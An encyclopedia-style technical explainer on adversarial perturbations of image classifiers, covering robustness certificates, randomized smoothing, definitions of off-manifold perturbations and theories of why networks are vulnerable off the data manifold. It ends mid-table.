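# Off-manifold adversarial perturbations and certificates by projection onto the data manifold

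## Background: adversarial perturbations and robustness certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a classifier's input that makes the classifier give a different answer, usually a wrong one. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to see. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a given input within a stated region will alter the classifier's answer. Many adversarial perturbations seem to work by pushing an input away from the data manifold, the thin set on or near which natural inputs lie. Certificates by projection exploit this by having the classifier map every input onto an approximation of the manifold before classifying it. The construction uses elementary geometry and randomized smoothing, a way of obtaining certificates by adding noise.

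### Classifiers, perturbations and their size

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness. A list of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional input space, and a classifier assigns each point to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". A neural network typically does this by computing a score for every class and picking the highest. The research often uses two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and at the usual 224 by 224 pixels each one is a list of 150,528 numbers.

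The classifier receives x + δ, where x is the image and δ is the perturbation, also a list of d numbers. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit the discovery of adversarial perturbations to two independent groups, Biggio's in 2013 and Szegedy's in 2014. They add that such perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. Random noise of the same size mostly does no harm, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem.

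The size of a perturbation can be measured by its ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), the ℓ2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of a perturbation are close when it has three numbers, but can differ greatly when it has 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. A perturbation that shifts every number of a CIFAR-10 image by eight steps has an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, about 0.03, but an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An attacker limited by the ℓ2 norm can also concentrate the change in a few pixels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, or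 a thousand pixels by 8. Results under one norm therefore can't be compared directly with results under the other.

Undefended networks fail under much smaller perturbations. Brau and colleagues tested an ordinary 56-layer network on one CIFAR-10 image, measuring the margin between the winning score and the runner-up as they moved the image in the direction that reduces this margin fastest. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero over an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, equivalent to changing one color value of one pixel by 18 steps on the 0–255 scale.

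### Surviving attacks and having a certificate

Researchers test a classifier's robustness by searching for adversarial perturbations up to a fixed size and counting the test images on which the search fails. They usually use AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attack methods. Adversarial training, the most successful empirical defence, runs similar searches during training and trains the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. But a search can fail even when an adversarial perturbation exists, and Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed robust.

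A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every input in a stated region, called the certified region. If this region is a ball around x, its radius R is called the certified radius. Certificates are conservative, because there may be no adversarial perturbation even when no proof is found. The share of test images that a classifier classifies correctly with a certificate is therefore a lower bound on its true robust accuracy, and the share that it classifies correctly under attack is an upper bound.

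The two bounds can be very far apart. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and found that it withstood AutoAttack on 41.99% of test images at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255. A leading verification program, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten images, although it may well be robust on some of them.

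Robustness is easy to prove for some classifiers, such as a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers by the sign of the result, wᵀx + b. The distance from x to the boundary between the classes is |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖₂. For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), the distance is 5/5 = 1, so no perturbation shorter than 1 can change the answer. Deep networks have no such formula. Deciding exactly whether a common type of network is robust at a point is NP-complete, so the known exact methods become impractical as networks grow.

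One approach is to build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate L, its Lipschitz constant. If the top score leads by a margin M, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below M/(√2·L) can change the predicted class. Computing this certificate takes a single pass through the network, but every layer must have a limited rate of change. Randomized smoothing places no constraints on the network's design, which is a large part of its appeal.

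### Subspaces and orthogonal projection

A straight line through the origin of a plane is a subspace, because adding two of its points or scaling one gives another point on the line. Its orthogonal complement is the perpendicular line through the origin. Every point in the plane can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a point on the first line and a point on the second. Orthogonal projection onto the first line keeps the first part and drops the second, which gives the point on the line nearest to the original point.

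Suppose the line runs in the direction of the unit vector u = (0.8, 0.6), and let x = (2, 1). The coordinate of x along the line is uᵀx = 0.8·2 + 0.6·1 = 2.2, so its projection is 2.2·u = (1.76, 1.32). The part removed by the projection is (0.24, −0.32), which has length 0.4 and is perpendicular to u. Moving x any distance in that perpendicular direction leaves its coordinate along the line at 2.2.

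The same construction works in higher dimensions. A p-dimensional subspace of the input space is described by p unit vectors at right angles to one another, which form the columns of a matrix U with d rows. The p numbers Uᵀx are the coordinates of the projected input within the subspace, and UUᵀx is the same point in the original d coordinates. The perturbations that the projection sends to zero, those with Uᵀδ = 0, form the subspace's orthogonal complement, also called the nullspace of the projection, which has dimension d − p. With d = 3,072 and p = 100, the projection keeps 100 dimensions and removes 2,972. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a perturbation is the sum of the squared lengths of the part the projection keeps and the part it removes, so projection cannot lengthen a perturbation.

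### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, the base classifier, into a new one, g. The answer of g at x is the class that f gives most often when random Gaussian noise disturbs x. The noise is independent in each of the d numbers and has standard deviation σ. Earlier work had proved weaker guarantees for the same idea; Cohen and colleagues proved the sharpest possible one and gave the procedure that later work adopted:

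1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies of x, say 100, and note the most frequent class, A.
2. Run f on a much larger number of fresh noisy copies, say 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound p on A's true share of the vote.
4. If p is above one half, return A with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses fresh copies because reusing the draws that picked the winner would bias the estimate in its favor. The third step usually uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard interval for an unknown proportion, as in the baseline of *RRISE* (2026). In the last step, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

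With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Roughly 99,100 votes out of 100,000 would support that value of p at 99.9% confidence. A narrow majority, such as p = 0.6, gives a radius of only 0.06.

The formula follows from a worst-case argument. All that the procedure establishes about f is that at least a share p of the noise cloud around x lands on inputs that f assigns to A. Now shift the input by δ, and the cloud moves with it. Among all base classifiers consistent with the share p, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the shift, A's share under this classifier is

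Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier consistent with p keeps at least as many votes, so the radius holds for all of them, whatever their architecture. Cohen and colleagues also proved the converse. For any δ longer than R there is some base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed answer changes. Nobody can certify a larger region from the vote alone, and any extension of it needs further knowledge of the classifier.

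More noise stretches the radius but also makes the images harder to recognise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give figures for one CIFAR-10 classifier under different noise levels. With σ = 0.25 it was right on 86.61% of images at radius zero and certifiably right on 57.02% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but on none at radius 1.0. With σ = 1.0 the three figures were 47.98%, 32.17% and 19.34%. The zero has a simple cause. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies proves only that p exceeds about 0.9993, which caps the radius at 0.8 when σ is 0.25. (High dimension brings further limits.)

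The guarantee also holds only with a stated confidence. Because it relies on random draws, the customary setting allows each certificate a 0.1% chance of being false, which permits up to ten false certificates on average over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The certificate applies to g, not to the base classifier f, which may remain just as fragile. Users of g must estimate its answer from a finite number of noisy copies, so an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can sometimes bring the vote close enough to a tie that the procedure abstains.

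A certificate shows that a classifier's answer is constant around an input, but not that the answer is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. An extreme case is a classifier that always predicts "cat". *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) observes that constant classifiers certify their predictions for the majority class at every radius. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, the "cat" classifier would be certifiably correct on 10% of images at any radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the classifier is both correct and certified at a given radius, and it makes sense to read that figure beside the accuracy on unperturbed images.

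Errors in the program that carries out a robustness proof can also make the proof wrong. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier declared a model robust at a given radius on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, although attacks within that radius succeeded on many of the digits.

### Robustness in 2026

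In 2026 the gap between empirical and certified robustness is still wide. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared defended models published up to 2024. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, the most robust model had 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the best undefended model reached 99.5% on clean images. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the highest certified accuracy at the same perturbation size was 40.39% for a specialised architecture and 35.84% for common ReLU networks; at 2/255 the highest was 65.08%. Under the ℓ2 norm, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant to certify 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). Its best results on ImageNet were 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at radius 1. Smoothing does considerably better on ImageNet. Sun and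 colleagues report 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1 for a smoothed classifier that first cleans the noisy copies with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Cohen and colleagues reported 49% and 37% at these radii in 2019. However, smoothing requires thousands of network evaluations per image and has a small chance of error, while Lipschitz certificates have neither drawback.

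## What makes a perturbation off-manifold

The manifold hypothesis holds that natural data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold inside a much larger input space. A k-dimensional manifold is a set that looks like flat k-dimensional space at close range. The Earth's surface, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. It looks flat to someone standing on it, and latitude and longitude are enough to locate any point. For images, turning the object slightly or changing the light gives another plausible photograph, while most other ways of altering the 3,072 numbers in a 32×32 color image give something like static.

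Estimates of the manifold's dimension support the hypothesis. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) applied three estimators based on how data points spread around their neighbours. The estimates were 9, 28 and 32 for CIFAR-10 and, in the same order, 38, 13 and 15 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. No single estimate is very reliable, since the method that gave the lowest figure for CIFAR-10 gave the highest for MNIST, but all of them are far below the dimension of the input space. Enlarging photographs of dogs and churches from 64 to 320 pixels a side multiplied the input dimension by 25 but barely changed the estimates.

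Nobody knows the manifold of natural photographs exactly, so researchers work with substitutes and use "off-manifold" in at least four senses: by distance, by direction, by variance and by human perception.

### Distance and direction

Under the most direct definition, a perturbation δ is off-manifold if the distance from the perturbed input x + δ to the nearest point of the manifold is above zero. In practice, the distance must be larger than it usually is for natural inputs.

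Another definition uses the direction of δ. At each point x of a k-dimensional manifold, the tangent space contains the directions that run along the manifold and has k dimensions. The normal space contains the directions at right angles to these and has d − k dimensions. Every perturbation at x is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part, and it is off-manifold to the extent that the normal part is large.

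If the manifold is flat, the two definitions agree, because the distance equals the length of the normal part. On a curved manifold they can disagree. For example, on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, the step (0, 1) from the point (1, 0) has no normal part, but it ends at (1, 1), about 0.41 from the circle. The step (−2, 0) from the same point is entirely normal, but it ends at (−1, 0), which is also on the circle. The disagreement is smaller for short steps. A tangent step of length 0.1 ends only about 0.005 from the circle.

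A perturbation can also succeed by mixing the two parts when neither would work alone. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this with an example in the plane. The data fill the segment from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis and all belong to one class. The classifier's boundary is at height 1 above most of the segment but dips to height 0.1 over ten narrow strips, which together cover a tenth of it. Suppose an attacker can move a point by 0.2. Moving it along the segment never changes the classifier's answer, and moving it straight up does so only for the 10% of points under a dip. But a diagonal move can reach a dip from every point on the segment, so it always succeeds. With more and narrower strips, the share of points vulnerable to a purely normal attack shrinks towards zero, while the diagonal attack still works on all of them.

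### Low-variance principal components

Principal components give a definition that can be computed from a dataset. The first principal component is the unit vector along which the images vary most after the mean image is subtracted, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. In *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022), the first component of a set of object images separated dark pictures from bright ones and accounted for about 24% of the variance. The first five components, all coarse patterns, together accounted for about 40%.

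Let the first p components form the columns of U. A perturbation is off-manifold to the extent that its squared length lies in the remaining d − p components. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) studies the case where the whole perturbation lies in the projection's nullspace. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) computes separate components for each class.

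The number of components that count as "the manifold" depends on how much variance one keeps. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that CIFAR-10 needs 98 components for 90% of its variance and 216 for 95%, while MNIST needs 86 and 153. Pfrommer and colleagues give 620 components for 99% of the variance of CIFAR-10. The remaining 2,452 components account for the other 1%, so on average a discarded direction carries about 390 times less variance than a kept one. There is still no sharp boundary, so a perturbation along component 400 is off-manifold if one keeps 216 components and on-manifold if one keeps 620.

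Even 98 is several times the largest estimate of the manifold's dimension, and 620 is about twenty times that estimate, because the manifold is curved. Suppose a single white dot can sit anywhere in a black row of 32 pixels. The dot's position is enough to describe every image, yet the 32 images point in 32 different directions. Once the mean is subtracted, their variance is spread evenly over 31 components, and no flat subspace of lower dimension holds them all. Measurements of how the outer ear filters sound may be a real example. *Dataset Augmentation and Dimensionality Reduction of Pinna-Related Transfer Functions* (2020) reports that reaching 99% of the variance took 112 of the 118 components, and gives a curved manifold as one possible explanation.

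A perturbation can therefore leave the manifold without leaving the subspace. The average of two CIFAR-10 images, say a cat and a truck, looks like a double exposure rather than an ordinary photograph. But a flat subspace that contains both images also contains their average, so the projection leaves it unchanged. If the manifold has 32 dimensions and the subspace has 620, the projection preserves perturbations in 588 dimensions perpendicular to the manifold at each image.

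### Perception, size and distribution

Haldar and colleagues describe an attack as natural, or on-manifold, if a person can perceive it, and as unnatural, or off-manifold, if a person cannot. In their example, both kinds of attack make a network mistake a handwritten 5 for a 3, but the unnatural one makes only minor changes to the background. Their theorems, however, define the two kinds by orthogonal projection. The two definitions match only if people overlook exactly the changes that the projection removes, which is an assumption about images and may not hold for other data. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) instead describes on-manifold changes as the imperceptible ones, because they preserve the usual relations between the columns of a table.

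Off-manifold perturbations can also be large. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack and searched for large changes that leave a network's answer correct. On CIFAR-10 the changes reached an ℓ2 norm of about 16, roughly nine times the norm of a shift of 8/255 in every pixel value, and the images became coloured noise. The network still gave the original answer every time, with confidence close to 1, but a second network, trained separately, recognised only 48.5% of the images. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, also report that such inputs occur throughout the input space and not only near the data. These inputs belong to the network's perceptual manifold, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns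 to a class, and which is distinct from the data manifold.

An input is out of distribution if it is unlike those that the source of the training data produces. Everything well off the data manifold is out of distribution, but an out-of-distribution input can still lie on the manifold if that means the manifold of natural photographs in general. For example, a sharp photograph of a teapot lies on that manifold but is out of distribution for CIFAR-10, which has no teapot class. Borji tried detectors of out-of-distribution inputs on the dissolved images. Those that used the network's confidence flagged none of the images, but one that measured distance in the network's internal features flagged all of them until Borji designed the attack to evade it.

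### Where adversarial examples lie

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold. They built a dataset, FONTS, with a known manifold. A program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifts, shears, scales and rotates them according to six numbers. For a given adversarial image, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the six numbers that produced the drawing closest to that image.

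They also used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters whose manifold is unknown. They approximated the manifold around each original image by the flat subspace through that image and its 50 nearest neighbours, then projected the adversarial image orthogonally onto this subspace.

On FONTS, the drawing closest to an adversarial example was almost always the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the full length of the perturbation, so the adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles. The result was the same on EMNIST. Stutz and colleagues' explanation is that if training makes the error equally low everywhere along the manifold, the error must rise fastest at right angles to the manifold.

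The measurement alone is weaker evidence for this explanation than it may seem, because a random perturbation would make nearly the same angle with the manifold. A random direction in 784 dimensions has on average only 50/784, or about 6%, of its squared length inside a given 50-dimensional subspace, so a random perturbation would end up at a distance from the subspace of about 97% of its own length. The near-right angle does show that ordinary attacks do not move mainly along the manifold.

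An attack does not have to leave the manifold either. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image on the manifold that the network misclassifies even though its original class is still the most probable. The second condition excludes a 5 that has turned into a 6. To find such images in datasets other than FONTS, they trained a generative model for each class that compresses an image into ten numbers and redraws it from them. They then searched for small changes to the ten numbers that made the network misclassify the redrawn image. One such change removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover.

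These examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. They also became rarer as the networks learned from more images, in step with the ordinary test error. Stutz and colleagues conclude that they are simply the network's mistakes on natural inputs it has not seen. The result is clearest on FONTS, where the program draws every image exactly. The learned models sometimes produced unrealistic images, especially of faces.

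Under the variance definition, Xiao and colleagues found adversarial examples both on and off the manifold. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 92.14% of clean images correctly. Attacks confined to the first 500 components of an image's class reduced accuracy to 12%, and attacks confined to the last 500 reduced it to 22%. An account of adversarial examples that covers only off-manifold perturbations therefore leaves out a large part of the problem.

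*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and attacked photographs in CLIP, a widely used vision-language model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings and compares them. The attacked embeddings had more energy in directions that clean ones rarely use, and the ten leading components of the clean embeddings reconstructed them less accurately. The two groups also differed along the leading components, most strongly in the first 20, so the attacks did not act only in rarely used directions. These findings concern the manifold of embeddings and do not establish where attacked photographs lie relative to the manifold of photographs.

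An embedding's distance to the nearest clean embeddings was a good sign of an attack. When an attacked ImageNet photograph was paired at random with a clean one, the attacked image had the larger distance in 99.65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But this held only for attackers who ignored the detector. In a test with captioned photographs, attackers who took it into account lowered the figure from 99.99% to 67.82% for CLIP and from 99.75% to 51.38% for another model, ALBEF. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe their method as robust to such attacks, and some of their other detectors did hold up better, but the ALBEF result is hardly better than guessing. Attacks on these models usually push embeddings off the manifold, but attackers can largely avoid this when they have a reason to.

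### Four hard cases

Some background pixels in EMNIST have the same value in every image. If an attacker raises one of them by 0.2, the change lies along a direction in which the data have no variance. It is perpendicular to the manifold and moves the image 0.2 away from it, so the definitions by distance, direction and variance all count it as off-manifold. A definition based on whether people notice the change is less stable, because a faint speck escapes notice and a bright one is obvious, even though anyone would still read the same character. Whether a person would change the label is a more useful test than whether they would see the change.

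Adding a large multiple of the first component moves a photograph parallel to the subspace and can make it far brighter than any in the dataset. Under the variance definition, this perturbation is on-manifold however long it is, because all its energy lies in a component that the projection keeps. It is clearly off-manifold when judged by distance, and a person would see a washed-out picture.

Melamed and colleagues argue that a network should ignore perturbations at right angles to the data, because they bring the input no closer to any other class. This is correct if all classes share one flat subspace, since by Pythagoras' theorem such a step increases the input's distance to every data point. The argument fails if the classes lie on separate sheets, because a step at right angles to one sheet can lead to another class.

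Suppose two equally common classes fill two parallel segments of length 10, one unit apart. A step of length 1 perpendicular to the segments can move a point from one class to the other. The step is off-manifold if judged by its direction, but it ends on the manifold. The variance is 8.33 along the segments and 0.25 across them, so the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance. A rule that keeps only enough components to reach 95% would then discard the only direction that separates the classes.

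*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case with birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of the animals, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies little but distinguishes the animals that wing length doesn't. Because the paper defines off-manifold directions by their low variance, adding a beak to an insect is an off-manifold change that changes its class from insect to bird.

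Gaussian noise of equal strength in all 3,072 numbers has on average 80% of its energy outside the first 620 components. It is mostly off-manifold by variance and almost entirely normal to the manifold by direction, yet it rarely changes a network's answer when it is small. Pfrommer and colleagues found that attacks confined to the low-variance components succeeded much more often than random noise of the same size. Being off-manifold is therefore not enough to make a perturbation adversarial; its specific direction matters too. Projection also does not make noise look natural. If the whole input is noise, the projection keeps about a fifth of its energy as coarse blotches, which the classifier still has to assign to one of its ten classes.

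## Why ordinary networks change their answer off the manifold

Training data constrain a network only where there are data. Suppose every training input lies on the horizontal axis of a plane, so that x₂ = 0, and the class depends on the sign of x₁. The functions x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ agree on every training input, but a downward step of just over 0.01 from the point (1, 0) changes the sign of the second function and leaves the first unchanged. The same can happen on curved manifolds. Anders and colleagues proved in 2020, in a theorem that *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates, that a function can be zero everywhere on a smooth manifold and still have almost any chosen rates of change at right angles to it. Since the data allow both steep and flat functions, the reason networks end up steep must involve how they are trained.

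### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues traced the steepness to the random numbers from which training starts. Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons. Neuron i multiplies the input by a weight vector wᵢ and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. The network adds up these outputs with weights uᵢ,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢᵀx),

and answers by the sign of N(x). Each entry of wᵢ starts as a random Gaussian number with variance 1/d. Each uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random, and training changes only the wᵢ. All the training inputs lie in a flat subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ directions at right angles to the data.

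Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. The error on an input x depends on wᵢ only through wᵢᵀx, so the direction for wᵢ that reduces it fastest is a multiple of x. Every step therefore adds a combination of training inputs to wᵢ, and all of these inputs lie in P. The part of wᵢ orthogonal to P, written ŵᵢ, keeps its random starting value throughout training. It has no effect on the network's output for inputs in P, because ŵᵢᵀx = 0 for every such x, but it can change the output once a perturbation moves the input out of P.

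Theorem 4.1 gives the size of this effect. Take a point x₀ in P and let k be the number of neurons active there, meaning those with wᵢᵀx₀ ≥ 0. The gradient of N at x₀ points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random start, the part of the gradient orthogonal to P has length at least

√(kℓ / (2md)).

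The orthogonal part of the gradient is a sum of k random vectors uᵢŵᵢ, one for each active neuron. Each ŵᵢ has a squared length of about ℓ/d, and multiplying by uᵢ divides this by m. Independent random vectors are nearly at right angles in high dimension, so the squared length of the sum is about the sum of the squared lengths, kℓ/(md). The extra factor of 2 in the formula allows for random deviation from this estimate.

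If half the neurons are active and half the directions are orthogonal to the data, the bound is √(½ · ½ · ½), or about 0.35. For a 620-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, with half the neurons active, it is about 0.45. An input with 3,072 entries of size 1 has length 55. If the output at that input is 2 and falls steadily by 0.35 per unit of distance, it reaches zero after a step of 5.7, about a tenth of the input's length. This estimate is rough because the rate can change along the way.

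### One direction for every input

Theorem 5.1 proves that the answer really does change. Add up the ŵᵢ of all neurons with negative uᵢ and subtract those of all neurons with positive uᵢ. A step in the resulting direction raises the input of every neuron that pushes the output down and lowers the input of every neuron that pushes it up. A long enough step makes a positive output negative, and a step the opposite way makes a negative output positive. The same line works for every point of P, including points that the network never saw in training. The step needs a length of at most

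8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weight opposes the current answer. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 5(me^(−ℓ/16) + d^(−1/2)), which is about 91% at d = 3,072.

The proof also requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), so that chance overlaps between the different ŵᵢ stay small. At d = 3,072, a network of eight neurons needs 2,730 orthogonal directions, and a network of nine needs 3,181, which is more than the input space has. Even at ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, the limit is about 209 neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

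The bound on the step is loose as well. With eight neurons, two of which are active and oppose the answer, and 2,730 orthogonal directions, the bound is 48 times the output. For an output of 2, that exceeds the length of the input. The theorem is more useful for its scaling. If the proportions stay fixed, the bound does not grow with d, while the length of a typical input grows like √d. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, Theorem 4.1 is more informative because it has no width condition.

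### Two remedies

Shrinking the random starting weights should help, since they cause the problem. If the entries of wᵢ start with standard deviation β, the orthogonal part of the gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), again with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Reducing β from the standard 1/√d to 1/(d√2) lowers the bound to 1/√d, or 0.018 at d = 3,072.

The other remedy is weight regularization, a penalty of ½λ times the squared length of the weights. At each training step it multiplies ŵᵢ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size, and the training data do nothing to counteract this shrinkage. After T steps the bound has shrunk by the factor (1 − ηλ)^T. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the bound reaches the same 0.018 after about 87,000 steps.

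Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. Attacks orthogonal to the data and unrestricted attacks then needed larger perturbations. Attacks within the 32 dimensions were almost as easy as before, as the theory would suggest, because training overwrites the starting weights there.

### Training to convergence

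Haldar and colleagues object that this mechanism disappears if training continues long enough. On data that the network classifies correctly, the trained parts of the weights keep growing without limit while the ŵᵢ stay the same size, so the ŵᵢ become a vanishing share of the weights. In the limit, every weight vector is proportional to a combination of training inputs and has no part orthogonal to P. Real training stops well before that, and Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights still matter in practice, but they looked for a cause that remains at convergence.

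In one model, the data form several clusters, each on its own flat sheet of s dimensions. The sheets are parallel, and each is shifted by a random amount with standard deviation τ in each of the d input coordinates. A fully trained network's weights are combinations of training inputs, so they contain these shifts. For clean inputs from one cluster, the shift only adds a constant to each neuron's input. An attacker can change the network's answer without moving the input along its sheet by adding the shifts of clusters from the other class and subtracting those of the input's own class.

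The theorem bounds the required perturbation size in terms of the dimension gap g = d − s. For K clusters divided in fixed proportions between the classes, an off-manifold perturbation succeeds at an ℓ2 norm of order s/(τ√(Kg)) and an ℓ∞ norm of order s√(log g)/(τg). Because the assumptions require τ² to shrink roughly like s/d, the ℓ2 bound falls towards a constant as the gap grows, and the ℓ∞ bound falls to zero. The on-manifold ℓ2 bound is about the same size or slightly smaller, so the theorem gives no reason to expect off-manifold attacks to be shorter under the ℓ2 norm. Their advantage is under the ℓ∞ norm, because they can spread a given ℓ2 length over many more input coordinates.

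Haldar and colleagues tested the prediction by adding a uniform grey border to MNIST images. A border three pixels wide raises the dimension from 784 to 1,156 and adds no information. Smaller ℓ2 attacks succeeded against networks trained on the padded images, and the effect levelled off as the border widened, as predicted. The team also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. All reached 99% accuracy, but networks trained at higher resolutions were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. This second test is weaker evidence, because going from 64 to 320 pixels multiplies the ℓ2 length of an attack with a fixed ℓ∞ norm by five, so the attack would probably do more damage whatever the shape of the data.

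### The dimpled manifold model

Both theories concern small networks and flat data. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) addresses deep networks and curved manifolds, with support from experiments rather than proofs. In its account, training first moves the boundary between the classes close to the whole manifold, then forms shallow dimples in the boundary that put each group of training images on its correct side. The boundary then passes just below a picture of a cat and just above a picture of guacamole. Shallow dimples are easier to make than a steep wall between the classes, but they leave every image a short step from the other side. That step is nearly at right angles to the manifold, which would explain why a perturbation that changes the network's answer from cat to guacamole looks like noise rather than guacamole.

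Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in two and three dimensions. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the decision boundary. This distance dropped quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, which fits the model, although it was already small before training began.

The dimpled model also offers an explanation for a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. In a two-class version, a second network trains only on adversarial images made using a first network, with labels that look wrong to people, yet it classifies ordinary images well. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice. In the dimpled model, the attack moves each cat from just above the first network's boundary to just below it, where it is labelled "guacamole".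 The second network must put its own boundary above the moved cats, close to where the first network had it, so the original cats lie on the cat side again. Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary.

Their main measurement compares attacks on and off the manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. Small changes to that list move the reconstruction along a flat subspace, and they confined attacks either to this subspace or to its orthogonal complement. On CIFAR-10, on-manifold attacks needed an average ℓ2 norm of 1.87, over six times that of unrestricted attacks, while off-manifold attacks needed only 1% more than unrestricted ones.

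Much of this difference comes from the number of dimensions available to the attack. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, confined attacks to random subspaces. If a network is roughly linear near an image, a random n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space contains n/d of the gradient's squared length, so an ℓ2 attack within it must be √(d/n) times as long as an unrestricted one. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the factor is d/n. Their experimental results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet closely matched these factors. The table compares Shamir and colleagues' measurements with the factors for random subspaces of the same dimensions, all as multiples of the length of an unrestricted attack.

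| Dataset | Manifold dimension | On-manifold, measured | On-manifold, if random | Off-manifold, measured | Off-manifold, if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.64 | 7.0 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.23 | 4.9 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
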